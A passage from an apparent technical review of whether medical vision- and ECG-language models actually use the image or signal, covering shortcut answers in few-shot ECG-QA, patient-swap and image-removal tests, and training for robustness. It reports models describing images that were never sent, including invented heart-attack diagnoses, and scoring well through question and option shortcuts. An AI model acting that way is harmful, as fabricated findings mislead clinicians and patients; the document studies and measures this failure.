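A two-way episode might have the classes "atrial fibrillation, yes" and "left bundle branch block, no". In the ten support examples, every question about atrial fibrillation has the answer yes, and every question about left bundle branch block has the answer no. The query questions come from the same two classes, so they follow the same pattern. A model could answer them all correctly without the ECG by learning to say yes to one topic and no to the other.

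The ECG becomes necessary only if both classes concern the same attribute, as with "atrial fibrillation, yes" and "atrial fibrillation, no". Such pairs should be rare. The 32 yes/no test classes can form 496 pairs. Each attribute can supply one yes and one no, so at most 16 pairs, or 3.2%, share an attribute. If half the classes are yes and half are no, the pairs divide up like this:

| The two classes | Number of pairs | What is enough for full marks |
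|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 240 | Repeating that answer |
| Different answers, different attributes | At least 240 | Recognising the topic of the question |
| Different answers, same attribute | At most 16 | Reading the ECG |

The ceiling of 16 assumes that the test data also contains the opposite of every test class. If the team split the 156 classes at random, less than 1% of opposite pairs would, on average, have both classes in the test data.

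This depends on how the software chooses the classes for each episode. The paper's appendix does not give a rule, and the model card that jialucode published under the paper's title lists settings only for the number of classes and examples. So the shortcut is only an inference for two-way episodes, because the software could pair each yes with the no to the same question. No rule could remove the shortcut entirely in five-way episodes, because a yes/no question has only two answers and five classes must therefore involve at least three questions.

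The fusion module processes the ECG and not the question, but it could still learn which question goes with which answer because the language model reads its output together with the question. *HeartLLM* (Yang, Sun and Shi, 2025) describes the ECG features in this design as soft prompts, vectors that steer a frozen language model much as written instructions would. Fifteen updates could turn these features into something like "say yes to atrial fibrillation and no to bundle branch block", whatever the ECG shows.

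A better objection is that the model scores too low to have fully learned to answer from the topic. Doing so would get at least 98% of the yes/no questions right, but even the reported accuracy is only 89.0%.

The scores fit better with a cruder shortcut, in which a model ignores both the ECG and the question and gives whichever answer is more common in the support set, guessing when there is a tie. With equal numbers of yes and no classes, this would be right 74% of the time in two-way episodes and 68% in five-way ones. Measured by ROUGE, Gemma scored 75.8% and 60.8% with five examples per class, and Llama scored 79.9% and 66.2%. Neither model clearly beats this shortcut in the five-way episodes, and Gemma barely beats it in the two-way ones. A model that mostly copied the more common answer would also be unaffected by missing leads.

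ECG-QA itself does not have this weakness to the same degree. Oh and colleagues trained a model on the questions alone, and it scored 67.7% on yes/no questions, the same as always giving the most common answer. In ECG-QA, the same question is paired with some ECGs for which the answer is yes and others for which it is no. Sorting the data into classes with a single answer, and then testing on a few classes at a time, makes it possible to infer the answer from the question.

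Results on ECGs from a second hospital are also consistent with the shortcut. On the MIMIC-IV-ECG version of ECG-QA, the model scored 49.1% on choice questions without meta-adaptation, which seems to mean without the updates on the support set. With adaptation it scored 85.7%, slightly more than on PTB-XL. Ten examples are very few for learning what a new finding looks like on an ECG, but plenty for learning which answers to expect in an episode. Tang and colleagues interpret the improvement as successful adaptation to new data, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

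Accuracy on the choice questions was 4.9 points lower with lead I alone than with all the leads, which is some evidence that the model uses the ECG for diagnosis. Even this evidence is ambiguous, because blanking eleven leads changes the vectors that the language model receives, and that could change its answers even if it was not using the vectors for diagnosis.

### Runs that would settle it

Four additional runs would separate a model that reads the ECG from one that relies on the question or the support answers:

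| Run | If the model reads the ECG | If it uses a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| No ECG | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Another patient's ECG | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Yes and no classes for one attribute | Well above 50% right | About 50% right |
| Lead I alone, by diagnosis | Rhythm holds up, axis and anterior infarction suffer | Little change for any diagnosis |

The team could remove the ECG only from the query questions, which would show how much the existing model depends on it. Removing it from training and the support set as well would show how high a model can score from the questions and support answers alone. Swapping in another patient's ECG would test the existing model more cleanly than removing the ECG, because the input would still look normal and a drop in score couldn't be a reaction to blank data. The substitute should come from a patient for whom the correct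 answer is different.

Breaking the results down by diagnosis would take the least extra work, because Tang and colleagues already report this breakdown for complete ECGs. The model scored 89.3% on yes/no questions about the heart's axis. If it scored the same with lead I alone, it would have to be getting some of its answers from something other than the trace.

The most informative run would use yes and no as the classes for a single attribute. The topic would then be the same throughout the episode and the support answers would be evenly split, so neither shortcut would work and guessing would score 50%. The team would need to score whole answers, because also counting a token that is always correct would raise the score for guessing to 75%. Repeating the run with different wordings and fewer leads would test robustness in a model already shown to read the ECG.

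## Stable answers that do not depend on the patient's data

A model that ignores the ECG gives the same answers with one lead as with twelve, which is one possible explanation for the steady yes/no scores in Tang and colleagues' study. A model that reads the ECG well may also keep its answers, because the remaining lead may show what the doctor asked about. Only the second model is robust, but the first will score at least as high on a test that only counts unchanged answers.

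Rewording tests also fail to detect a model that always says yes, because its answers never change. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* that the medical model LLaVA-Med-7B said yes every time it answered a question about a chest X-ray.

### Ways to test for grounding

To find out whether an answer depends on the patient's data, a tester has to keep the question fixed and change the data.

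| Change to the data | What the result can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image or ECG | How many questions the model can answer from the text | The model may still use the image when it has one |
| Blank or random input | Whether the answer needs real data | The model may react to the strangeness of the input |
| Another patient's data, same correct answer | Whether irrelevant differences between patients change the answer | A model that ignores the data passes |
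| Another patient's data, opposite correct answer | Whether the answer follows the evidence | A model that misreads the data fails too |
| Edit or cover the finding | Whether the answer depends on that part of the data | Other signs of disease, or traces of the edit, may remain |

Removing an input is the easiest test to run, but its results are also the easiest to overinterpret. A model that gets 80% of questions right with images and 65% without may still use the image whenever it has one and rely on the text alone only when the image is missing, just as doctors can often guess a diagnosis from the patient's history but still look at the X-ray.

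Testers can also degrade the image in steps, as in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026). One of its measures identifies claims that a model still makes in its written reasoning when the image is gone.

### Chest X-rays from the wrong patient

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran two tests on 2,499 PSF-Med questions about whether a finding was present. In one, they replaced each X-ray with a plain grey image. In the other, they replaced it with the X-ray of a randomly chosen patient.

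| Model | Questions with at least one flip | Same answer with a grey image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

They suggest that MedGemma-27B owes some of its consistency to stable guesses from the text, and that current models trade consistency against use of the image. Three models are too few to establish a trade-off, and CheXagent doesn't fit it. It changed its answers most often, yet by both measures it used the image less than MedGemma-4B did.

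Both measures also depend on how common the findings are. If a share π of patients have a finding, two random patients differ on it 2π(1 − π) of the time. At π = 11%, a perfect reader would change its answer on 19.6% of swaps, the same rate as MedGemma-27B. If that reader treated a grey image as normal, it would also keep its answer for the 89% of patients without the finding. Prevalence does not explain the gap between the two MedGemma models, since they answered the same questions. MedGemma-4B may use the image more, or its answers may just be less stable.

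A smaller check by Sadanandan and Behzadan suggests that consistency and use of the image can go together. In 200 cases where radiologists had marked the finding, they measured how much of the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of the input) fell inside the marked area. The share was 8.4% when the answer flipped and 14.2% when it stayed the same. They acknowledge that attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses.

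Lotfinia and colleagues avoided the problem with random swaps by choosing the replacement X-rays according to the correct answer. For each question that a model had answered correctly, they swapped in one X-ray with the same correct answer and one with the opposite. Let A be the percentage of answers that the model keeps when the correct answer is the same, and B the percentage that it changes when the correct answer is the opposite. The score is:

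A + B − 100

A perfect reader scores 100. A model that does not use the image keeps every answer, so it scores 100 + 0 − 100 = 0. A model that answers at random with even odds also scores 0, because A and B are both 50 and 50 + 50 − 100 = 0.

The table shows the results for six systems on questions about whether a finding was present. RAD-DINO is a set of simple classifiers, one for each finding, that receive only the image. Gemma's score differs slightly from the sum because it covers only the questions that Gemma answered after both swaps.

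| System | Kept, same correct answer (A) | Changed, opposite correct answer (B) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 0 |

LLaVA-Med ignores the image. Mistral changed about as many answers when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed, so its changes don't follow the evidence. The other four systems use the image. On a second collection of X-rays, all the systems fell into the same groups.

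Gemma kept 46% of its correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer. RAD-DINO, which receives no text, kept 40% of its correct answers, so most of Gemma's failures could come from misread X-rays or incorrect labels rather than from the wording of the questions. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports and may have made mistakes. The test is good at detecting a model that ignores images, but it cannot show whether a model's errors come from misreading images or relying on text.

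Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this. Lotfinia and colleagues gave all 2,548 of their questions to MedGemma-27B-text, a language model that receives no image. It got 55.3% right, more than LLaVA-Med (47.9%) or Mistral (46.6%), which both had the X-rays. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, so that always answering yes would have scored 100%, the text-only model scored 91.8%, higher than even Gemma.

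The text-only model's advantage disappeared on questions that need the image, where it scored 53.0% and Gemma scored 63.4%. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated these scores by averaging the accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and the accuracy on questions whose answer is no, so a model that always answers yes or always answers no would score 50%.

Their removal tests show how much the results depend on a model's default answer. With no image, Gemma declined every question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen kept 64.3% of its correct answers. But Qwen's swap results were not very different from Gemma's. When the team replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat, Gemma mostly replied that it could not answer because there was no chest. Qwen answered no, which is correct for every patient without the finding.

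The team also blacked out the area where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's and 17.5% of Qwen's. A black box of the same size in a far corner of the image changed only 3% to 10%, so the models use the marked area for some answers. RAD-DINO changed only 6.3% of its correct answers, although the image is its only input. It may use signs elsewhere in the X-ray, so a low rate on this test does not prove that a model ignores the image.

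None of the systems that use the image was more confident in correct answers that depended on the marked area than in correct answers that did not. A doctor therefore cannot use a system's confidence to spot answers that did not depend on that area. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored 50% to 73%.

### Journal questions without their images

The chest X-ray audit tested open models that anyone can download. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, tested larger commercial models on 743 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 1,141 from *JAMA*. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images, and the models were tested with and without the images. The researchers also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible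 to answer without the image. Random guessing on those would score 20%.

| Model | NEJM, with / without images | JAMA, with / without images | 175 image-dependent questions, with / without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% / 67.6% | 86.6% / 82.9% | 66.3% / 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 65.0% | 84.8% / 74.9% | 67.4% / 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% / 67.0% | 84.8% / 82.7% | 61.7% / 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% / 66.5% | 80.5% / 78.4% | 58.9% / 33.7% |
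| GPT-4o | 66.9% / 37.3% | 69.9% / 68.9% | 46.3% / 3.4% |

The high scores without images are partly legitimate, because some questions can be answered from the text alone. Clinicians who reviewed the two sets judged that this was true of most JAMA questions, and GPT-5's score on that set fell by only 3.7 points without the images. If the 175 image-dependent questions are all among the 743 NEJM questions, GPT-5 answered about 77% of the remaining NEJM questions correctly without an image. A doctor who read the same case descriptions might also do well.

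The 37.7% on the image-dependent questions is harder to excuse, since the text was supposed to contain no clues. To find the source of this advantage, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell with each replacement and reached 20.0%, the level of chance, when all four wrong options were new. The correct option was still there, so the clue must have been in the original set of options. Question writers may choose wrong options that resemble the right one, so a model could find the right one by picking the option most similar to the others. GPT-5 may also have memorised some of the questions, many of which are online.

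With the image, the same replacements raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%. On the altered questions, accuracy was 71 percentage points higher with the image than without it. GPT-5 was clearly using the image, but this does not demonstrate expert reading, because unrelated options are easy to rule out.

Gu and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from another test, in which they replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. The researchers see the falls as a sign that models have learned to pair certain images with certain answers, but acknowledge that the new images may be harder to read.

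The same numbers are also evidence that GPT-5 uses the image on some questions. A model that ignored the image would give the same answer to both versions of a question, so if it got 83.3% of the originals right, it could get at most 16.7% of the new versions right. GPT-5 got 51.7% of the new versions right, so it must have changed its answer to match the new image on at least 35% of the questions.

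#### Guessing and declining

Guessing on this exam is not a clinical error, because the prompts told the models to reply only with one of the options and wrong answers carried no penalty. By the abstention rule, a 37.7% chance of being right justifies an answer only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than about 0.6 times the benefit of a right one. This condition holds for an exam without penalties but rarely for a diagnosis.

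GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the image-dependent questions because it usually declined to answer, even though the prompt asked it to choose an option. This is the lowest score in the last column of the table, although declining was arguably the best response. GPT-4o seems to have declined selectively, since it lost only one point on the JAMA questions, which can usually be answered from the text alone.

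Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "Unknown" so that the models could abstain. Without the image, accuracy rose to 42.9% for GPT-5, 45.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 42.3% for o4-mini. Accuracy for o3 fell from 37.7% to 34.3%, although they describe the change as a boost for all the models.

A rise is what one would expect from a model that never chooses "Unknown", because it has one fewer wrong option to fall for. If GPT-5 is right with probability *p* = 0.377 and spreads its errors evenly over four wrong options, removing one of them gives:

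p / (1 − (1 − p)/4) = 44.7%

GPT-5's actual score was close to this, so it probably seldom chose "Unknown". The prompt did not specify that "Unknown" was the right answer when the image was missing, and it would be a poor answer in an ordinary exam.

The overall robustness score that Gu and colleagues compute partly rewards models for ignoring images. One of its five components deducts points for any accuracy a model loses when the images are removed from the full NEJM and JAMA sets, so a model that never used the images would get full marks for that component.

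### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

Exam rules do not justify describing an image that was never provided. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 open-ended questions about images, such as a request to check a retinal photograph for signs of diabetic disease, and sent them to leading models with no images or further instructions. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average.

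Models responded as if they could see a missing image more often when the prompt included a common instruction to base their statements on the visual evidence. With that instruction, most did so 90–100% of the time. The companies' own chat apps flagged the missing image more often, but adding a line that said the message had one attachment removed the difference.

For medical images, the invented findings were often serious. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a final diagnosis from a missing ECG, chest X-ray, brain scan, pathology slide or skin photograph, repeating the request 200 times for each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but answers naming a disease outnumbered them. For ECGs, the invented diagnoses included ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a heart attack that needs treatment within hours to reopen a blocked artery.

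These prompts also falsely stated that there was one attachment, which imitates a failed upload where the software still records a file. The model might behave better if nothing suggested that an image existed. An invented normal result can also be dangerous. GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray that nobody had sent. By contrast, when Selivanov and colleagues left out the ECG trace, ECG-LLM responded with a request for it.

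#### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. The models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average, and more on medical benchmarks than on general ones. Most of the prompts required exactly one answer, so the point about exam guessing also applies here.

The percentage of accuracy kept without images includes lucky guesses. On a yes/no benchmark, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them keeps 50/80, or 62.5%, of its accuracy. Subtracting the chance score from both figures before dividing is fairer. The table does this for two medical benchmarks, using the counts in *Mirage* and assuming that every question has five options.

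| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Accuracy kept | Kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy), GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA (medical exams), GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
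| MedXpertQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Even after the correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept more than half of their advantage over chance. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest scores with images and the lowest without, so it seems to have gained more from the images than the others did. A central claim in *Mirage* is that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them, but on both of these benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro's gain was larger.

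To get a purer test of vision, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions. This filter is too aggressive, because even three models guessing at random among five options would eliminate 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). It also tends to leave questions whose text points to a wrong answer. Even with the images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, which is below chance.

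#### A text-only model at the top of a benchmark

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, without any images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On test questions it had not seen in training, the model outscored all the leading image models and beat the average radiologist by more than ten percentage points.

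The base language model was about nine months older than ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. It must have learned shortcuts, such as which kinds of answer tend to be correct for which kinds of question. This is strong evidence against ReXVQA as a test of image reading, but weaker evidence about the image models, which had lower scores and may not have used the same shortcuts.

Telling a model that the image is missing can also change its text-only score. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when it was told this and asked for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the model works differently when it behaves as though it has an image, but they have not shown how. Testers who disclose the missing image may therefore underestimate how well a model can score from the text alone.

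### An ECG model without its ECG

ELF, an ECG-language model, barely used the ECG in one version of its paper but depended on it heavily in the next. In *Encoder-Free ECG-Language Models*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) built ELF to find out whether such models need a separate encoder. In the basic design, a single layer converts all 15,000 voltages of a five-second recording into one vector, which the language model receives with the question.

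The first version of the paper describes training and testing ELF on ECG-QA with real ECGs, with every voltage set to zero, and with the question alone.

| Training input | Test input | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Real ECG | Real ECG | 31.4% |
| Zeros | Zeros | 28.1% |
| Question only | Question only | 30.1% |
| Question only | Real ECG | 37.1% |

Researchers concluded that current ECG-language models make no meaningful use of the ECG and rely on language priors, which are expectations learned from text. They also warned that a model can score well on yes/no and choice questions by always giving the most common answer.

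The strangest result is in the last row of the table, where a model that had never received an ECG in training did best when it was given one. The layer that converts the ECG had presumably learned nothing, so the extra points can't have come from reading the recording. Merely adding a vector to the input may have shifted the style of the answers towards the exact wording that the scoring requires. Differences of a few points between the other rows are therefore hard to interpret.

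ELF's low score suggests that it hardly learned the task, so it is also a poor guide to whether a better model would use the ECG. If at least a fifth of the test questions were yes/no, always giving the most common answer for each question type would have scored higher.

In the same paper, Han and colleagues also tested other models with zeros in place of the ECG. The accuracy of OpenTSLM, which handles several kinds of medical recording, fell slightly, from 18.6% to 15.8%. GPT-5-mini, which received the ECG as a picture, fell further, from 24.5% to 14.7%. They took this larger drop as a sign that GPT-5-mini was responding to the picture, which now showed twelve flat lines.

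The revised version reports much larger drops for ELF itself. It uses ECG-QA-CoT, a question set derived from ECG-QA, and a design that splits the recording into pieces and gives the language model 50 vectors instead of one.

| Input to the revised ELF | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Real ECG | 58.6% |
| Question only | 39.9% |
| Zeros | 39.8% |
| Random noise | 37.8% |

The ECG now adds almost 19 points, although the question alone still accounts for about two-thirds of the score. If the same trained model received all four inputs, the drop in score without the ECG shows that it depends on the ECG. A model trained only on questions might recover some of the loss. A useful further test would be to swap in the ECG of a patient with a different diagnosis.

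The two versions differ in their questions, language model, design and training, so no single change explains the reversal. Results in the revised paper suggest that the design and training changes may have contributed. With the same language model, the one-vector design scored 42.3% on the new questions, only slightly more than the 50-vector design scored with no ECG. The 50-vector design scored a similarly low 40.3% when the team cut the size of the training steps to a tenth.

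Longer training also helped another variant of ELF, which scored 37.2% after one pass through the training data and 55.2% after ten. Models may learn the patterns in the questions first and learn to read the ECG only later. If so, a test on a briefly trained model would exaggerate how much ECG-language models rely on text.

### Erased lesions and the newest models

*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (November 2026) tested whether several recent models still reported a lesion (an area of abnormal tissue) after it had been erased from an image. The test also included images that had never contained a lesion.

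| Model | Correct on images with a lesion | Reported a lesion after its removal | Reported a lesion where there had never been one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% |
| Lingshu-7B | 52.7% | 32.0% | 12.5% |

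The newest models still report a lesion in 41% to 62% of images from which it has been erased. They report far fewer lesions in images that never had one, so something else in the edited images must prompt the answer. It could be changes in the surrounding tissue, which may be a legitimate reason for suspicion, or a blemish left by the editing.

Removing the whole image would not test whether a model uses the right part of it. GPT-6 Astra could pass such a test by asking for the missing image, but still base its answer on the wrong part when given an image.

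The edited images seem to contain enough information for a better answer. MedScope-4B, a small model that the researchers trained on images edited this way, reported a lesion in only 9.6% of the erased cases, while getting 84.9% of the lesion images right. It may have learned to look for the lesion itself or to recognise the edits.

A model that rarely reports erased lesions can still do poorly when a lesion is present. Lingshu-7B, an open medical model, reported erased lesions less often than any of the commercial models, but it was right on only about half of the images that did contain a lesion.

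## Training methods that make answers more stable

Developers have tried two main ways to make a model's answers more stable when inputs are missing or questions are reworded. One is to train the model on incomplete ECGs and reworded questions. The other is to keep the same training but change how the model is run, for example by rewriting every question in a standard wording.

### Hiding leads during training

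*Lead-agnostic Self-supervised Learning for Local and Global Representations of Electrocardiogram* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2022) introduced random lead masking, which blanks each lead with a probability of 50% during pretraining, the early stage in which an encoder learns from recordings without diagnoses. The encoder had to identify hidden stretches of the signal from a list of candidates and produce similar vectors for the two halves of a ten-second recording. Tang and colleagues' few-shot study used an encoder trained with the same kind of masking.

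The twelve ECG leads can be present or absent in 4,096 combinations, and masking makes each combination equally likely. About 85% of draws leave four to eight leads, and only 1 in 341 leaves a single lead. The encoder therefore trains mostly on ECGs with roughly half their leads and very rarely on single-lead ECGs like those a smartwatch records.

After pretraining, the team adapted the encoder to diagnosis separately for each of five lead sets, replacing the missing leads with zeros. The table gives scores on the PhysioNet Challenge's scale, where a perfect classifier gets 1 and one that always outputs "normal" gets 0. A diagnosis close to the correct one earns partial credit. The last column shows scores for encoders that the team pretrained on that lead set alone, without masking and using only the hidden-stretch task.

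| Leads | No masking | Random masking | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 0.717 | 0.732 | 0.714 |
| Six limb leads | 0.616 | 0.662 | 0.696 |
| I, II and V2 | 0.656 | 0.714 | 0.730 |
| I and II | 0.586 | 0.656 | 0.710 |
| I | 0.482 | 0.554 | 0.614 |

Masking helped most when few leads were left, did not reduce performance on complete ECGs, and needs no extra data. But a separate encoder for each reduced set of leads always did better. With lead I alone, the masked encoder scored 0.178 lower than with twelve leads. A separate encoder for lead I scored 0.060 higher than the masked one, so roughly a third of the loss came from using one general encoder rather than from the missing leads. Training a separate encoder for every combination is impractical, since one round of pretraining took 24 hours on four graphics processors.

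These scores apply best to a device that always records the same leads, because the team adapted the encoder to each set of leads before testing it. The pretraining task may also make it harder for a model to detect a missing lead, because it trains the encoder to produce similar vectors from two halves of a recording even when different leads are blank in each. That is useful for a question about heart rate, but a model asked about lead V4 has to detect when V4 is missing.

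Another approach uses a model trained on twelve ECG leads as a teacher for a student model that receives only one. According to *Guiding Masked Representation Learning to Capture Spatio-Temporal Relationship of Electrocardiogram* (2024), the student learns to use the teacher's internal representation of the full ECG. The student still can't detect an infarct that left no trace in that lead.

Some ECG-language models are built to accept varying sets of leads. anyECG-chat (2025) is one, and its developers present it as a general model for "flexible ECG input". Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-R1*, describe anyECG-chat as able to write reports, locate abnormal waveforms and answer open questions. Flexible input allows a missing lead to be left out, which RELAY's results suggest is better than sending a flat line. However, the model may still answer questions that the available leads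 cannot settle.

### ECG-R1 and a missing signal or image

ECG-R1, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, deals with a different kind of missing input. It can take an ECG as a signal, a picture of the traces, or both, but a clinic might have only the signal or only the picture.

The main comparison for ECG-R1 is with GEM, an earlier model that also takes both a signal and an image. GEM passes its signal vectors through an alignment layer and then through the same projector as the image, and they enter the language model at the place reserved for the image. This design more or less depends on an image being present. ECG-R1 gives the signal and the image their own encoders, projectors and places in the prompt, so either can be missing without affecting the other.

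Jin and colleagues then train the model with a method they call interleaved modality dropout, which randomly removes or reorders inputs while keeping the target answer the same. The model gets only the signal a quarter of the time, only the image another quarter, and both the remaining half. When it gets both, their order is reversed a tenth of the time.

The models were tested on 2,381 ECGs. "Diagnosis accuracy" is the share of separate diagnostic points that a grading model marked as at least partly correct, so a report can score well and still miss the most urgent finding. Removing the image reduced GEM's accuracy by a relative 28%, which would take it from 74.7% to about 54%.

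| Model | Signal and image | Signal only |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | 74.7% | About 54% |
| ECG-R1 trained without dropout | 82.0% | 36.8% |
| ECG-R1 trained with dropout | 80.3% | 77.9% |

The middle row shows that without dropout, ECG-R1 did worse than GEM on the signal alone, despite its separate encoders. So dropout during training produced the robustness, and the new design was not enough by itself. Dropout lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when both inputs were present, which is worth accepting for a clinic that often lacks one of them.

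ECG-R1's lead over GEM on complete inputs has other causes. Jin and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, write 30,000 training interpretations that followed a textbook's procedure for reading an ECG. They later rewarded ECG-R1 for mentioning the right evidence at each step. With the same ECGs and no reward stage, replacing GEM's style of training text with the new one raised accuracy from 74.3% to 79.3%.

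DeepSeek also graded the answers, so it may have given higher scores to text that resembled its own. *GEM* (2025) used GPT-4o as the grader, which Jin and colleagues consider too lenient about missed diagnoses. They had a third model, GLM-5, grade the answers again. ECG-R1 still scored higher on diagnosis, with 83.3% to GEM's 79.0%, but GEM scored higher on the validity of its statements about individual leads.

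Jin and colleagues also compared the report that each model wrote from the signal alone with the one it wrote from the image alone. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, ECG-R1 scored 0.97 and GEM 0.92. This measure is of little use because two ECG reports share most of their vocabulary, and so score high, even when one has the wrong diagnosis. ECG-R1 without dropout also scored 0.92, although its accuracy on the signal alone was only 36.8%.

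#### What the cardiologists thought

Four licensed cardiologists rated the models' reports for 100 randomly chosen ECGs on a scale of 1 to 5. PULSE, in the table, is a model that interprets ECG images.

| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning | Clinical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.83 | 2.80 | 2.66 |
| PULSE | 3.97 | 3.34 | 3.89 |
| GEM | 3.89 | 4.03 | 3.84 |
| ECG-R1 | 4.34 | 4.48 | 4.38 |

The cardiologists rated the accuracy of ECG-R1's reports between 4, which means "mostly accurate", and faultless. Their ratings are better evidence than an assessment by another language model, though ECG-R1's fixed six-step format would have made its reports easy to recognise. The cardiologists rated the general quality of the reports and did not separately rate those with a missing input.

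ECG-R1 can give precise answers that are wrong. In one published example, it gave a corrected QT interval of about 440 milliseconds and ruled out significant prolongation, but the reference report lists a prolonged QT interval, a delay in the heart's electrical recovery that can lead to dangerous rhythms. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the model has difficulty measuring this interval.

### What ECG-R1's guarantees cover

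Jin and colleagues also prove two results about dropout. The first limits how badly the model can do in the worst of four situations: signal only, image only, both in the usual order, and both in reverse order. Risk here means the average of −log P(*y*), where P(*y*) is the probability the model gives to the reference answer. If α is the probability of the situation that training samples least often, then:

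worst-case risk ≤ average training risk / α

The worst situation has a weight of at least α in the average, and risk is never negative, so the average risk is at least α times the worst risk.

If training drops an input with probability *d* and reverses the order of a complete pair with probability *s*, the four situations have probabilities *d*/2, *d*/2, (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) and (1 − *d*)*s*. If *d* and *s* are both 0.5, each situation has probability 0.25, so α is 0.25 and the worst risk is at most four times the average. Jin and colleagues set *s* to 0.1, so reversed pairs make up only 5% of training and the bound rises to 20 times the average.

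For a missing image or signal, the same argument gives a bound of a factor of four, because each of those situations makes up 25% of training. Even this bound is loose, since it would allow the risk to quadruple when the image is missing. The measured fall from 80.3% to 77.9% is much better evidence than the bound.

The second result concerns consistency. Let *F* be the average difference between the model's answers from the image alone and from the signal alone, on a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no overlap). Then:

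*F* ≤ Δ + √(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2)

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the model's extra risk, compared with a perfect reader, on images and on signals. Δ is the difference that would remain between a perfect reader's answers from the two. Jin and colleagues treat Δ as negligible because the image and the signal show the same waveform. This was nearly true in their tests because software drew the images from the signals. A photograph that cuts off three leads would lack part of the signal, so Δ could be larger.

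When an ECG lead is missing, Δ can be large even for a perfect reader. Suppose a patient has inverted T waves only in V4, and 20% of patients whose other eleven leads look the same have this inversion. A perfect reader would give the inversion a probability of 100% with the complete ECG and 20% without V4, so the correct Δ for this patient is 0.8. A model that gave the same probability in both cases would be wrong in at least one of them.

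The worst-case bound would still hold for a model trained with leads dropped, but training could not bring the risk close to zero on questions that need the missing lead.

ECG-R1 keeps the target answer the same when an input is removed, which is right when the inputs are two copies of one ECG. Doing the same with individual leads would train a model to describe lead V4 without having received it. For questions that depend on a missing V4, the target should become a request for that lead. ECG-QA would be convenient for trying this because many of its questions name the lead, so software could identify which answers to change. The software would have to keep the original answer when a missing limb lead can be calculated from the others.

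### Training on paraphrases

The most direct remedy for flips is to train a model on several wordings of the same question. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* describes how this worked for MedGemma-4B. For each X-ray, the model received a question and a paraphrase and produced probabilities of yes and no for each, *P* and *Q*. Training reduced the sum of two penalties:

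½[D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P)] − log P(correct) − log Q(correct)

The part in brackets measures disagreement, using the same D as in Harada's comparison of prompts. It is zero when *P* and *Q* are equal, including when both are wrong. The other two terms penalise a low probability of the correct answer.

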